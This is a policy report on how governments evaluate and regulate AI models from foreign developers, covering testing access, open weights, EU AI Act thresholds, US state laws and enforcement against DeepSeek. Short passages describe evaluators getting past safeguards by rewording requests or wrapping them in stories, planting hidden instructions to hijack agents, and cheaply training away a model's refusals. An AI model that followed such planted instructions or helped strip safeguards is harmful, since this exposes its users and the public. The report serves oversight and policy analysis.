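# Safety evaluation of AI models developed in other countries: jurisdiction, access and the speed of testing

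## What changes when the model comes from abroad

A safety evaluation of an AI model measures what harm the model could help someone do and how well the safeguards around it work. The models discussed here are large general-purpose systems, such as OpenAI's GPT series or those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which write prose and code and increasingly carry out whole tasks by themselves. Much of this testing depends on arrangements between a government and the companies in its own territory. A government can summon a domestic developer (the company that trains a model), negotiate with it for early access and, where a statute allows, fine it. It has far less power over a developer abroad, whose model may still reach the government's own citizens on the day of release.

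A model counts as foreign-developed when its developer is established outside the jurisdiction whose rules are in question, so GPT models are foreign in the UK, the EU and China, and DeepSeek's are foreign in the UK, the EU and the United States. Much of the recent argument is about Chinese models used in the United States, but British and European regulators have the same problem with most of the leading models, including American ones.

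### What evaluators test for, and when

To test for dangerous capabilities, evaluators give the model tasks that a criminal or a hostile state might give it, such as finding a flaw in software and writing the code to exploit it, and score how far it gets. Tests of safeguards measure how hard it is to obtain that help in practice. Safeguards include the developer's training of the model to refuse certain requests (model-level) and the filters and monitoring that the developer or another operator runs around the model (system-level). Evaluators try to get past both, for instance by rewording a request or wrapping it in a story. Other tests cover hijacking. An AI agent (a model that acts through tools such as a browser or an e-mail account) reads text written by strangers, who can hide instructions in it. Evaluators plant such instructions and count how often the agent follows them instead of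 its user's.

In the United States, this work falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, took its present name in June 2025 and concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It had no permanent legal basis as of May 2026. In November, ABC News (2026) reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that CAISI had no permanent leader, that its staff were reporting to the White House and that it had stopped publishing its research. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's model-testing body, also examines models from abroad. It tested the cybersecurity safeguards of DeepSeek's models, according to *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from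 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI).

In a pre-release evaluation, the developer gives outside testers the model before the public has it, so a bad result can still lead the developer to change the model or hold it back. CAISI does these evaluations under voluntary agreements. When it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, CAISI said that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models still unreleased, and that developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can use these versions to measure what a model can do, including tasks it would otherwise refuse. OpenAI and Anthropic also have agreements, and all five companies are American or American-owned.

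Post-release evaluators start with the same access as everyone else. The Chinese company Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July. By then, anyone with enough computing power had been free to use the model for three weeks. Such a test can still warn users and inform policy, but it comes too late to delay the release. For a model like GLM-5.2, it also cannot lead to a recall, because of the form in which Z.ai released it.

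### Open weights and closed models

A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learns in training, which determine its output for a given input. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, usually through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive replies online. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford brief on the Chinese developers, describes openness as a gradient and notes that few companies also publish their training data and code. An evaluator who has downloaded the weights can therefore test a model for as long as she likes without anyone's permission, but she may still not know what data and code were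 used to train it.

Publishing a model's weights affects safety in two ways. First, publication cannot be reversed. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* points out that once the weights are out, nobody can limit how the model runs on someone else's server, and that withdrawing the official files would achieve little because copies would remain online. Second, system-level safeguards such as filters and account monitoring stay on the developer's servers. A person who downloads the model gets only the refusals trained into it, which further training can remove. A joint report of November 2026 by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party put the cost of removing the refusals from one recent Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

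A model's country of origin doesn't determine whether its weights are open, although public debate tends to treat the two as one issue. Chinese developers have mostly published their weights, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their flagship models closed and sell access to them. Rogin and Frankel call open release China's "dominant strategy" in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*. But Alibaba has kept some of its best models closed, and OpenAI has released an open-weight model. A government that planned only for downloadable foreign models would have no plan if a leading Chinese developer stopped publishing its weights.

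### Four routes from a foreign developer to a user

The most direct way to use a foreign model is through the developer's own app or API. When someone in Ohio types a question into DeepSeek's app, DeepSeek sees it, decides what filters apply, and can change the model or cut off the service. A 2025 congressional report, covered by CyberScoop, called DeepSeek's website and app "a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering on Americans' private data". That accusation is about the service and its data, and would stand even if the model itself were harmless. Some models are available only this way at first. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in the summer of 2026, it offered access through its own API and coding products and promised the weights two weeks later, according to SemiAnalysis. In the meantime, an outside evaluator with no special arrangement could test GLM-5.3 only as a paying customer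 could, through Z.ai's servers, where Z.ai could observe the tests.

Customers can sometimes use a foreign model through a domestic host, a company (often a cloud service) that runs someone else's model for its own customers. Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a Profound Threat* (2025) contrasted DeepSeek's own service with its R1 model, which could run on American servers because its weights were public. A customer using R1 this way deals with an American company under American law, and the data need not reach Chinese servers. The host can add its own filters, but it can't provide information about the model that it doesn't have. In NVIDIA's API reference for GLM-5.2, the entries for the size, collection and labelling of the training data all read "Undisclosed".

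Companies can also download the weights and run the model in-house. After seven months of document requests and briefings, the House committees documented this practice at Airbnb and DoorDash. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models for customer support. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that one powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb controls these models, but they run on machines that belong to a US service provider. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026), published when the investigation opened, reports that Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, has called Qwen "fast and cheap".

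DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the committees that its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. It had authorised 25 Chinese model families and put them to more than trivial use, a label it applied once the bill for running the models reached $5,000 (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says*). Because that threshold is low, the number 25 shows how widely DoorDash used Chinese models more than how heavily it relied on any one of them. DoorDash said it could switch away from most of these uses almost immediately, but estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take up to six months.

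Both companies take precautions when running the models. DoorDash treats model inputs and outputs as untrusted, and it checks model files against cryptographic hashes, which are digital fingerprints that change if anyone alters the file. A matching hash proves that the file is the one DoorDash meant to install, but it doesn't show what the developer's training put into that file. The committees warned that ordinary evaluations may miss ways in which Chinese models behave differently. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, called this part of their report "a bit handwavy", since hard-to-detect risks are probably a feature of any AI system. That criticism is fair, but a government evaluator who suspects a hidden flaw in an American model can ask the American developer how it trained the model, and has some prospect of an answer.

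A foreign model can also arrive inside a product sold under another name. In March 2026 Anysphere, the company behind the coding platform Cursor, released Composer 2 and sold it as its own flagship model. Anysphere had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI in Beijing, but this became public only after an independent developer identified the base model. SpaceX bought Anysphere in August. Anysphere has since told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

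Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes a similar case in Japan. In March, Rakuten launched its AI 3.0, partly funded by a government programme, as the country's largest model. People who inspected its configuration files found that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. In both cases, outsiders identified the underlying model from technical evidence. A customer who wanted to avoid Chinese models, or to look up test results for the underlying model, would not have known to ask what it was. Test results for Kimi K2.5 would also not establish how safe Composer 2 is, because Anysphere's further training could have strengthened or weakened the original's safeguards.

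### How much Americans use Chinese models

The committees found that Chinese open-weight models are "already widely used across the American economy" and that much of this use is hard to track. The available numbers support both findings, though none of them measures use directly.

The committees reported that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads over the preceding year on the leading repository for open models. Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a Chinese state-media article, gives the same figure and names the repository as Hugging Face, so both are probably quoting the same count. Meinhardt and colleagues put Chinese developers' share at 17.1 per cent for the year to August 2025, just ahead of American developers' 15.8 per cent. If the methods match, the Chinese share more than doubled in about a year. But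 the downloads come from all over the world, and they are a poor measure of use, since one copy of Qwen may serve every Airbnb guest who needs help and another may never be used.

The other set comes from OpenRouter, an American service that passes customers' requests to many models and counts the tokens, the short pieces of text the industry uses to measure and bill usage. By Uren's account of the committees' data, 60 per cent of token requests from the United States in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* attributes the whole 60 per cent to Chinese models. The two accounts conflict, because Uren's wording implies a Chinese share between just over 30 per cent and just under 60. AI Central's *The Undercut* cites data CNBC published in July that put Chinese models at between 30 and 46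 per cent of enterprise tokens on the platform since February, up from 4.5 per cent a year earlier. The exact share is uncertain, but any of these figures would represent a steep rise.

OpenRouter's customers are also not a fair sample of American business. Router customers often want the cheapest adequate model, and the committees found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API as Chinese ones. This would make the Chinese share higher on OpenRouter than in the economy at large. The committees stressed that router spending data could also "drastically understate" how common Chinese models are, because a company that runs downloaded weights on its own infrastructure does not appear in a router's billing records. Airbnb and DoorDash both said that they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. Nobody can yet say which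 error is larger. The three companies cannot settle the question, because the committees chose them as cases and described them as "illustrative, not exhaustive".

The cases show that a government may have little to base its authority on when a model comes from abroad. If the weights are downloaded, there may be no contract with the foreign developer, no payment and no data crossing the border. If the model has been renamed, there may not even be a label showing where it came from.

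A government that wants foreign models tested must first decide whom its law reaches. For Composer 2, the candidates include Moonshot, which trained the base model; Anysphere, which adapted and sold it; and any company whose programmers use it at work. The government must also find out what its evaluators can examine. Their access ranges from the full weights to what a customer can see of a model hosted abroad, and it seldom includes how the developer trained the model. Finally, the government needs to know how long testing takes, because a foreign competitor may release a model in the time needed to examine a domestic one thoroughly.

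## Which foreign models a safety law reaches

A legislature in Brussels or Sacramento has authority over what happens in its own territory but no direct authority over a training run in Beijing, so a safety law usually ties a foreign developer's duties to a local event, such as the sale of the model or its use by residents. Most of these laws also have a size test, so that the heaviest duties fall only on developers that trained with a very large amount of computing power (compute) or that earn a lot of money. A foreign model can fall outside the law because there is no such local event or because the size test isn't met.

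The EU has the most detailed rules on both points. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that have no leading AI developer of their own, but not the United States or China. It found that, of these twenty, only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

### What counts as entering the EU market

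The EU AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (Article 2). Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free.

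The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that placing a model on the market includes offering it through an API, a cloud service, a chatbot or a phone app, and uploading it to a public repository from which people in the EU can download it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. But the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and it has said it will base its enforcement on this reading.

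Releasing a model for free therefore doesn't keep its developer outside the law. Europeans can download GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, and on the Commission's reading that makes Z.ai a provider in the EU even if it has no European office or paying European customers. A hobbyist or university group that shares a model might escape the law because of the words "commercial activity", but Z.ai is unlikely to, because it also sells access to the models it releases for free.

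The Act has a second, broader rule for AI systems, the products that companies build around models. Article 2 covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU. Suppose an American recruitment firm runs a screening tool on servers in Texas and sends the rankings to an employer in Lisbon. The Act applies to the firm because the employer uses the rankings in the EU, even if the firm never offered the tool there.

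*The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024), a legal commentary, contrasts this with the EU's data protection law, which reaches foreign companies mainly when they offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. The commentary also notes that a recital in the AI Act's preamble refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, while the article itself does not require intention. The difference matters to a foreign company whose customer forwards results to the EU without telling it. In EU law, a recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it, so a cautious company would follow the article's wider wording.

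This second basis for jurisdiction covers AI systems, not models. If the Texan firm built its tool on a Chinese model, using the tool's rankings in Lisbon would not by itself make the Chinese developer a provider of a model on the EU market.

Under Article 2, the Act doesn't apply to systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, or to models developed and used only for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

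### What a provider owes, and the compute threshold

The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train it and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its developer used ten times that much compute. The leading language models all meet these criteria easily, so their providers have the documentation and copyright duties in Article 53.

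The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm that the most advanced models could cause. The model's provider has additional duties under Article 55, including evaluating the model. A free and open-source licence removes some of the Article 53 duties, but only for models without systemic risk.

| Duty | Open-weight model under a free licence, no systemic risk | Closed model, no systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
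|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Policy to comply with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Authorised representative in the EU, if the provider is foreign | No | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and attack | No | No | Yes |

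Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires a foreign provider to appoint a representative by written mandate before it places its model on the market, which gives the regulator someone within its jurisdiction. According to a summary published with the Act's text, the representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years and answers to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. If the provider breaks the rules, the representative must end the mandate and inform the AI Office.

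The open-source exemption is awkward here because it leaves the AI Office with no local contact for foreign developers whose models anyone can copy. The Commission justifies the exemption on the grounds that publishing the weights, architecture and instructions for use already makes a model fairly transparent. It also accepts that open weights may reveal little about the training data, so the copyright policy and training summary remain compulsory.

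For safety testing, the most important factor is whether a foreign model's training compute crosses the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The usual way to estimate a language model's training compute is to multiply the number of parameters (weights) it uses for each token by the number of tokens in its training data, then by six. In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek gave 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold. On this estimate, the EU's presumption of systemic risk would not apply to V3.

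Providers estimate a model's compute themselves, and the Commission allows an error of 30 per cent. They must add up compute over the model's whole life, so several releases built on one large initial training run count as one model. They must also include compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data they later throw away.

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, "parent" model. The developer's compute total need not include the parent's training, so a developer that distils a competitor's model can benefit from the competitor's compute while counting little of it as its own.

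A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will meet it. Because developers plan their compute in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate it before the main training run, and some will have to notify before training ends. It's unclear how this works for a foreign developer that hasn't yet decided whether to enter the EU, because Article 2 excludes development work before a model reaches the market.

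A provider whose model is above the compute threshold may argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but the burden of proof is on the provider, and the Commission won't accept the safeguards around the model as an argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

The Commission regards "most advanced" as a level that moves as the field advances, which makes the test harder to apply to a foreign model that trails the leaders. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The Commission could reasonably decide that such a model is no longer among the most advanced, even though anyone can download it and train away its refusals. A fixed standard of dangerous capability would avoid this problem, but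 it would cover more models every year as the field improves, including many from small companies.

Foreign providers may show that they comply by signing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which sets out specific steps for documentation, copyright and safety. A Chinese developer that refuses to sign may use other adequate means, though the Commission warns that it may then send the developer more requests for information and for access to the model. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) therefore overstates the Code's force when it says that companies outside the EU must follow all of its requirements to gain access to the market.

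### When another company becomes the provider

Companies that adopt a foreign model often train it further, as Anysphere did when it built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of the modified model if its own training used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model based on DeepSeek V3, that threshold would be about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission noted in 2025 that few modifications were likely to exceed the one-third threshold, and its *General FAQ* says that fine-tuning a model does not automatically give a company a provider's duties.

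The Commission justifies the threshold by arguing that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such extensive retraining will affect the model's risks. But compute is a poor measure of some changes. The House committees put the cost of removing one Chinese model's refusals at a few thousand dollars, which implies far less compute than a third of the original training. A company could therefore remove a model's safeguards and publish the result while staying well below the threshold. The Commission could still respond, because the one-third rule is only an indication, and the underlying standard is a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

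The rule also becomes stricter when the original developer keeps its training compute secret. If the company modifying the model doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the Commission instead sets the cutoff at a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for an original with systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10²² for any other general-purpose model. The lower figure is roughly a thirtieth of the cutoff for V3.

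A European company that fine-tunes GLM-5.2 could easily be unable to estimate the compute used to train it, since NVIDIA lists the size of the training data as undisclosed and the usual estimate requires that number. The company might therefore become a provider at a much lower level of fine-tuning compute.

The new provider's documentation and training summary need to cover only the modification and the new data. But if the original model carried systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the new provider has the full set of duties, including notification and evaluation.

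Two rounds of training can also push a model over the systemic-risk threshold when neither would alone, because a developer that starts from existing weights must count the compute used to train them. Suppose a Chinese developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a European company trains it further with 3 × 10²⁴. The European company has used more than a third of the original compute, so it becomes the provider, and the total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ puts its model over the threshold. The European company would then have to evaluate the model, even though the EU never required the Chinese developer to evaluate the original.

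Responsibility for a model can also move to a company that builds on it, if the original developer has ruled out its use in the EU. If a Chinese developer supplies a model to an American company, which builds it into a product and sells the product in the EU, the Commission considers the model to be on the EU market, with the Chinese developer as its provider. But if the Chinese developer has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including as part of other companies' systems, the American company becomes the model's provider, even if it has not changed the weights.

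For example, Tencent's licence for HunyuanVideo, an open-weight model that generates video from text, excludes the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea from the territory where people may use it. The guidelines do not settle whether such a clause is enough when someone in Paris can still download the files. If it is, the exclusion moves the duties from the company that knows how it trained the model to one that may know very little about it. The American seller could not honestly summarise training data it had never seen. But the rule gives the seller a reason to choose a model whose developer will accept responsibility in Europe.

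A developer that stays in the EU market need not change its model for European customers. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about how much the Act affects what companies sell elsewhere. Christoph (2026) argues that companies can easily follow AI rules in one market alone, since they can sell the same model everywhere and add fuller documents for Europeans. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the Code of Practice's safety measures apply to the model itself, so making a separate version for each market would cost too much and the European standard becomes the global one. Christoph's argument seems stronger for paperwork and Iradukunda's for safety training, particularly for open-weight models, because developers usually publish the same files worldwide.

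### One Chinese model by four routes

GLM-5.2 can reach a European user through Z.ai's own service, through a cloud host, by download, or inside another company's product. Z.ai released it in June 2026, so the Act's duties applied from the start. Models on the market before 2 August 2025, such as DeepSeek V3, have until August 2027 to comply. The extent of Z.ai's duties would depend on GLM-5.2's training compute and on whether its licence meets the EU's definition of free and open-source. That definition excludes licences that forbid commercial use or require a separate agreement once a product has many users.

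If Z.ai offers the model to Europeans through its own API, it is the provider. If the model has a qualifying licence and no systemic risk, Z.ai needs only the copyright policy and the public training summary. It keeps this exemption even if it charges for the API, because the European Commission allows paid services alongside a model that remains free to download. If the model has systemic risk, Z.ai must also provide the documentation, appoint a representative, and meet the evaluation and other safety duties. If Z.ai puts the model into its own chatbot for Europeans, it is the provider of that system as well.

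The order of release can also matter, because a model available only through its developer's paid platform does not qualify for the open-source exemption. If Z.ai sold GLM-5.3 to Europeans during the two weeks between its launch and the promised release of its weights, it needed an EU representative and full documentation from the first day. It could have dropped both once the weights were out, if the licence qualified and the model carried no systemic risk.

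When a European cloud company hosts an unmodified copy of GLM-5.2, Z.ai very probably remains the provider. "Placing on the market" means making a model available in the EU for the first time, and Z.ai did that by publishing the weights. In a similar example from the Commission, a developer who uploads a model to somebody else's repository remains its provider. The host may have duties for any system it builds around the model, but it doesn't have to evaluate the model itself.

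A bank in Amsterdam that downloads GLM-5.2 and runs it for its own staff is a deployer, and the Act covers the bank because it is in the EU. If the bank built the assistant itself, it may also be the provider of that system, with duties that depend on what the system does. A system that screens job applicants brings heavier duties than one that summarises meetings. The duties for the model itself stay with Z.ai, although the bank may have no contract with Z.ai and no way to get an answer from it.

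An American software company might fine-tune GLM-5.2, rename it and sell it in Europe. Renaming the model would not by itself transfer Z.ai's duties to the American company. If the company's training stays under the one-third threshold, Z.ai remains the provider of the model and the American company is the provider of the product. Above the threshold, the American company becomes the provider of the modified model and, because it is also foreign, may need its own representative in the EU.

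On all four routes, Z.ai is normally the company that would have to evaluate GLM-5.2, and only if the model carries systemic risk. A regulator can reach the European host and the Dutch bank much more easily, but neither is required to evaluate the model.

### South Korea, China and the American states

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, so a foreign company cannot avoid the law by keeping its servers and contracts elsewhere. Like the EU, South Korea requires some foreign companies to appoint a local representative, but only if they exceed user or revenue thresholds that the government sets by decree. A small foreign developer with a closed model would need a representative in the EU before its first sale there, but might never need one in South Korea.

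China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They don't apply to companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public, and they contain no compute or revenue threshold. Under Article 20, if a service provided from abroad breaks Chinese rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, can have other agencies take technical measures against it. A Chinese company that builds a public chatbot on downloaded American weights is the provider of that service and has the provider's duties, so the regulator does not need to reach the American developer.

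In the main American state laws, the first test is the developer's size. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Its fullest duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Developers that meet only the compute threshold have lighter duties, such as publishing a report when they release a new model. The definitions do not distinguish between American and foreign companies.

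The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and it identified large developers by how much they had spent on training compute. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments replaced the spending test with the $500 million revenue test. A company that spends heavily on training but earns little could therefore have counted as a large developer under the original test but not under the amended one.

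### Where a revenue threshold leaves Z.ai

CAISI reports that Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, about a fifth of the $500 million threshold in these state laws. Z.ai is therefore not a large developer under those laws in 2026, however much compute it used for GLM-5.2. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it was released.

Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022. At that rate, it would earn $210 million in 2026, $420 million in 2027 and $840 million in 2028. Because SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, its fullest duties could not apply to Z.ai until 2029.

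The argument for a revenue threshold is that complying with safety rules costs money, and legislators don't want to overburden start-ups with paperwork that a company like OpenAI has the staff to handle. Revenue is also fairly easy to check for a company with audited public accounts, such as Z.ai, which has been listed in Hong Kong since January 2026, but much harder to check for a private company abroad.

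But revenue is a poor measure of what a company can afford. According to CAISI, investors valued Z.ai at $65 billion in July 2026, more than 600 times its previous year's revenue. It's hard to argue that a company worth that much is too small to write a safety framework.

Revenue is also a poor measure of how widely an open-weight model is used. If thousands of American companies ran GLM-5.2 without paying Z.ai, as Airbnb and DoorDash do with other Chinese models, Z.ai's revenue and its duties in California would not change. The threshold makes more sense for a closed model, because more use normally brings in more revenue.

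The revenue test also affects Chinese developers very differently. Alibaba earns far more than $500 million from online shopping alone, so it exceeds the threshold regardless of what its models earn. A specialist such as Z.ai can release a stronger open-weight model and still fall below the threshold.

Removing the revenue test would not necessarily bring these developers under the state laws, because the compute threshold would remain. The estimated training compute for DeepSeek V3 is about a thirtieth of California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Schwab and colleagues, using published estimates, also place the French developer Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere below that threshold.

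## How a state enforces rules on a foreign developer

When a safety law covers a foreign developer, the regulator still has to make the developer comply. It can put pressure on the developer, the app stores that distribute its product, the cloud companies that host its model, or the businesses and agencies that use it. All of these are usually easier to reach than the developer, but most can do little about a dangerous model except filter it or stop offering or using it.

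### Requests, orders and fines under the AI Act

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and other information from a provider. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, according to a law firm's account on Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a provider to comply with the Act, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission says it would interfere with a model's availability only in extreme cases, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

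Article 101 sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the rules, ignoring a request for information, refusing access for an evaluation or disobeying an order. The 3 per cent limit is the higher one only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025, so its maximum fine would be €15 million, well over a tenth of that revenue. A company as large as Alibaba would risk only 3 per cent of its turnover.

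Collecting a fine could be difficult because courts do not usually enforce another state's administrative fines. The Commission would depend on whatever assets or income the developer has in Europe. A Chinese developer that sells API access to European customers has income there, but one that only publishes weights may have nothing in Europe to collect.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to the 24th, and Mondaq to the 29th. The later date is probably when they were announced, since Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, posted about them on LinkedIn that weekend.

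One set of requests concerned safety, including how providers secure their models, arrange outside evaluations and monitor the models after release. The other set, on copyright, went to companies that had neither published the required summary of their training content nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Virkkunen said that about 10 companies received the first set and about 20 the second, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright requests alone, but that is probably the total for both sets, as the Commission used the figure in Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

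The Commission at first refused to name the recipients of the requests or their countries, but in October Virkkunen told a group of European news agencies that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Neither that report nor TVN24's names the Chinese companies or makes clear whether the questions to them concerned safety or copyright. The EU has therefore used its new powers on Chinese developers, but nobody has publicly confirmed that it has asked one about safety testing.

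The requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. Under the Act's rules for certain AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it replies with false or misleading information. For general-purpose models, Article 101 also allows a fine for failing to comply with an Article 91 request. The AI Office will also need staff to follow up. Before August, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe, and Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies including OpenAI and DeepSeek.

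An order to withdraw a model works best if the model is closed. If Z.ai sold a model only through its own API, it could cut off every European customer on the day it received the order. Had it already published the weights, it could take down the official files but not the copies that others had downloaded.

### How DeepSeek answered data protection authorities

Data protection authorities brought cases against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, in 2025, long before the AI Office could act against such a company. The laws they enforce cover personal data, not dangerous capabilities, but their cases are the best evidence so far of how a Chinese developer responds to a foreign regulator.

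Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 what personal data it collected, where it stored the data and whether it used the data for training. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. This was a weak argument because DeepSeek was offering its app to Italians. On 30 January, the Garante called the answer completely inadequate, ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, which stopped new downloads but did not remove it from phones that already had it.

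DeepSeek later proved more willing to deal with Italian regulators. Italy's competition authority opened a case in June 2025 because DeepSeek gave users too little warning that its answers could be false. The authority closed the case in January 2026, after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve the warnings.

In South Korea, DeepSeek cooperated almost from the start. It appointed a local agent, admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law, and in February 2025 suspended new downloads on the advice of the Personal Information Protection Commission. The website and installed copies of the app kept working. In April, the commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including the text of their prompts, to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts, revised its privacy policy and returned to the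 Korean app stores at the end of the month.

Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, told DeepSeek in May 2025 to make its data transfers to China lawful or withdraw its app from German app stores. DeepSeek did neither. In June, she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act, which required them to review her report but let them decide whether to remove the app. Neither company announced that summer that it had removed the app.

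The Korean case had the clearest result, perhaps because the commission offered DeepSeek a way back into the stores. But in all three countries, the authorities acted against the app and the service behind it. A company in Milan or Seoul could still run DeepSeek's R1 on its own servers while these measures were in place. That would also have addressed the main complaint, since no user's data would have gone to China.

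### Commerce Department powers over hosts

The US Commerce Department can prohibit transactions in foreign information technology that it judges to be an unacceptable security risk. Its Information and Communications Technology and Services (ICTS) programme covers technology from companies under the jurisdiction of "foreign adversaries", which include China and Russia. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues that Commerce could use this power to stop American companies from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to Chinese APIs, and cites two precedents.

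In June 2024, the US Commerce Department banned the products of the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky. Russian law can compel Kaspersky to help the intelligence services, and antivirus software has deep access to a user's computer. The department considered that combination an unacceptable risk, however well the software performed. The equivalent for AI would be to ban the products of a developer such as Moonshot because of its ties to the Chinese security services.

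Commerce also barred Kaspersky from sending updates to American customers after September 2024. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, so the ban affected copies that people had already installed. A language model on a company's own server keeps working without updates from its developer.

The second precedent is the connected-vehicle rule of January 2025, in which Commerce prohibited a defined category of car technology if a company under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction had designed, developed or supplied it. A similar rule for AI would automatically cover a Chinese developer founded next year, whereas the Kaspersky approach would need a new decision for each company. But Commerce would have to decide how to treat models like Composer 2, which an American company made by further training a Chinese model. Leaving such models out would let companies avoid the rule by slightly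 modifying a Chinese model, but to include them all, Commerce would need a way to find them.

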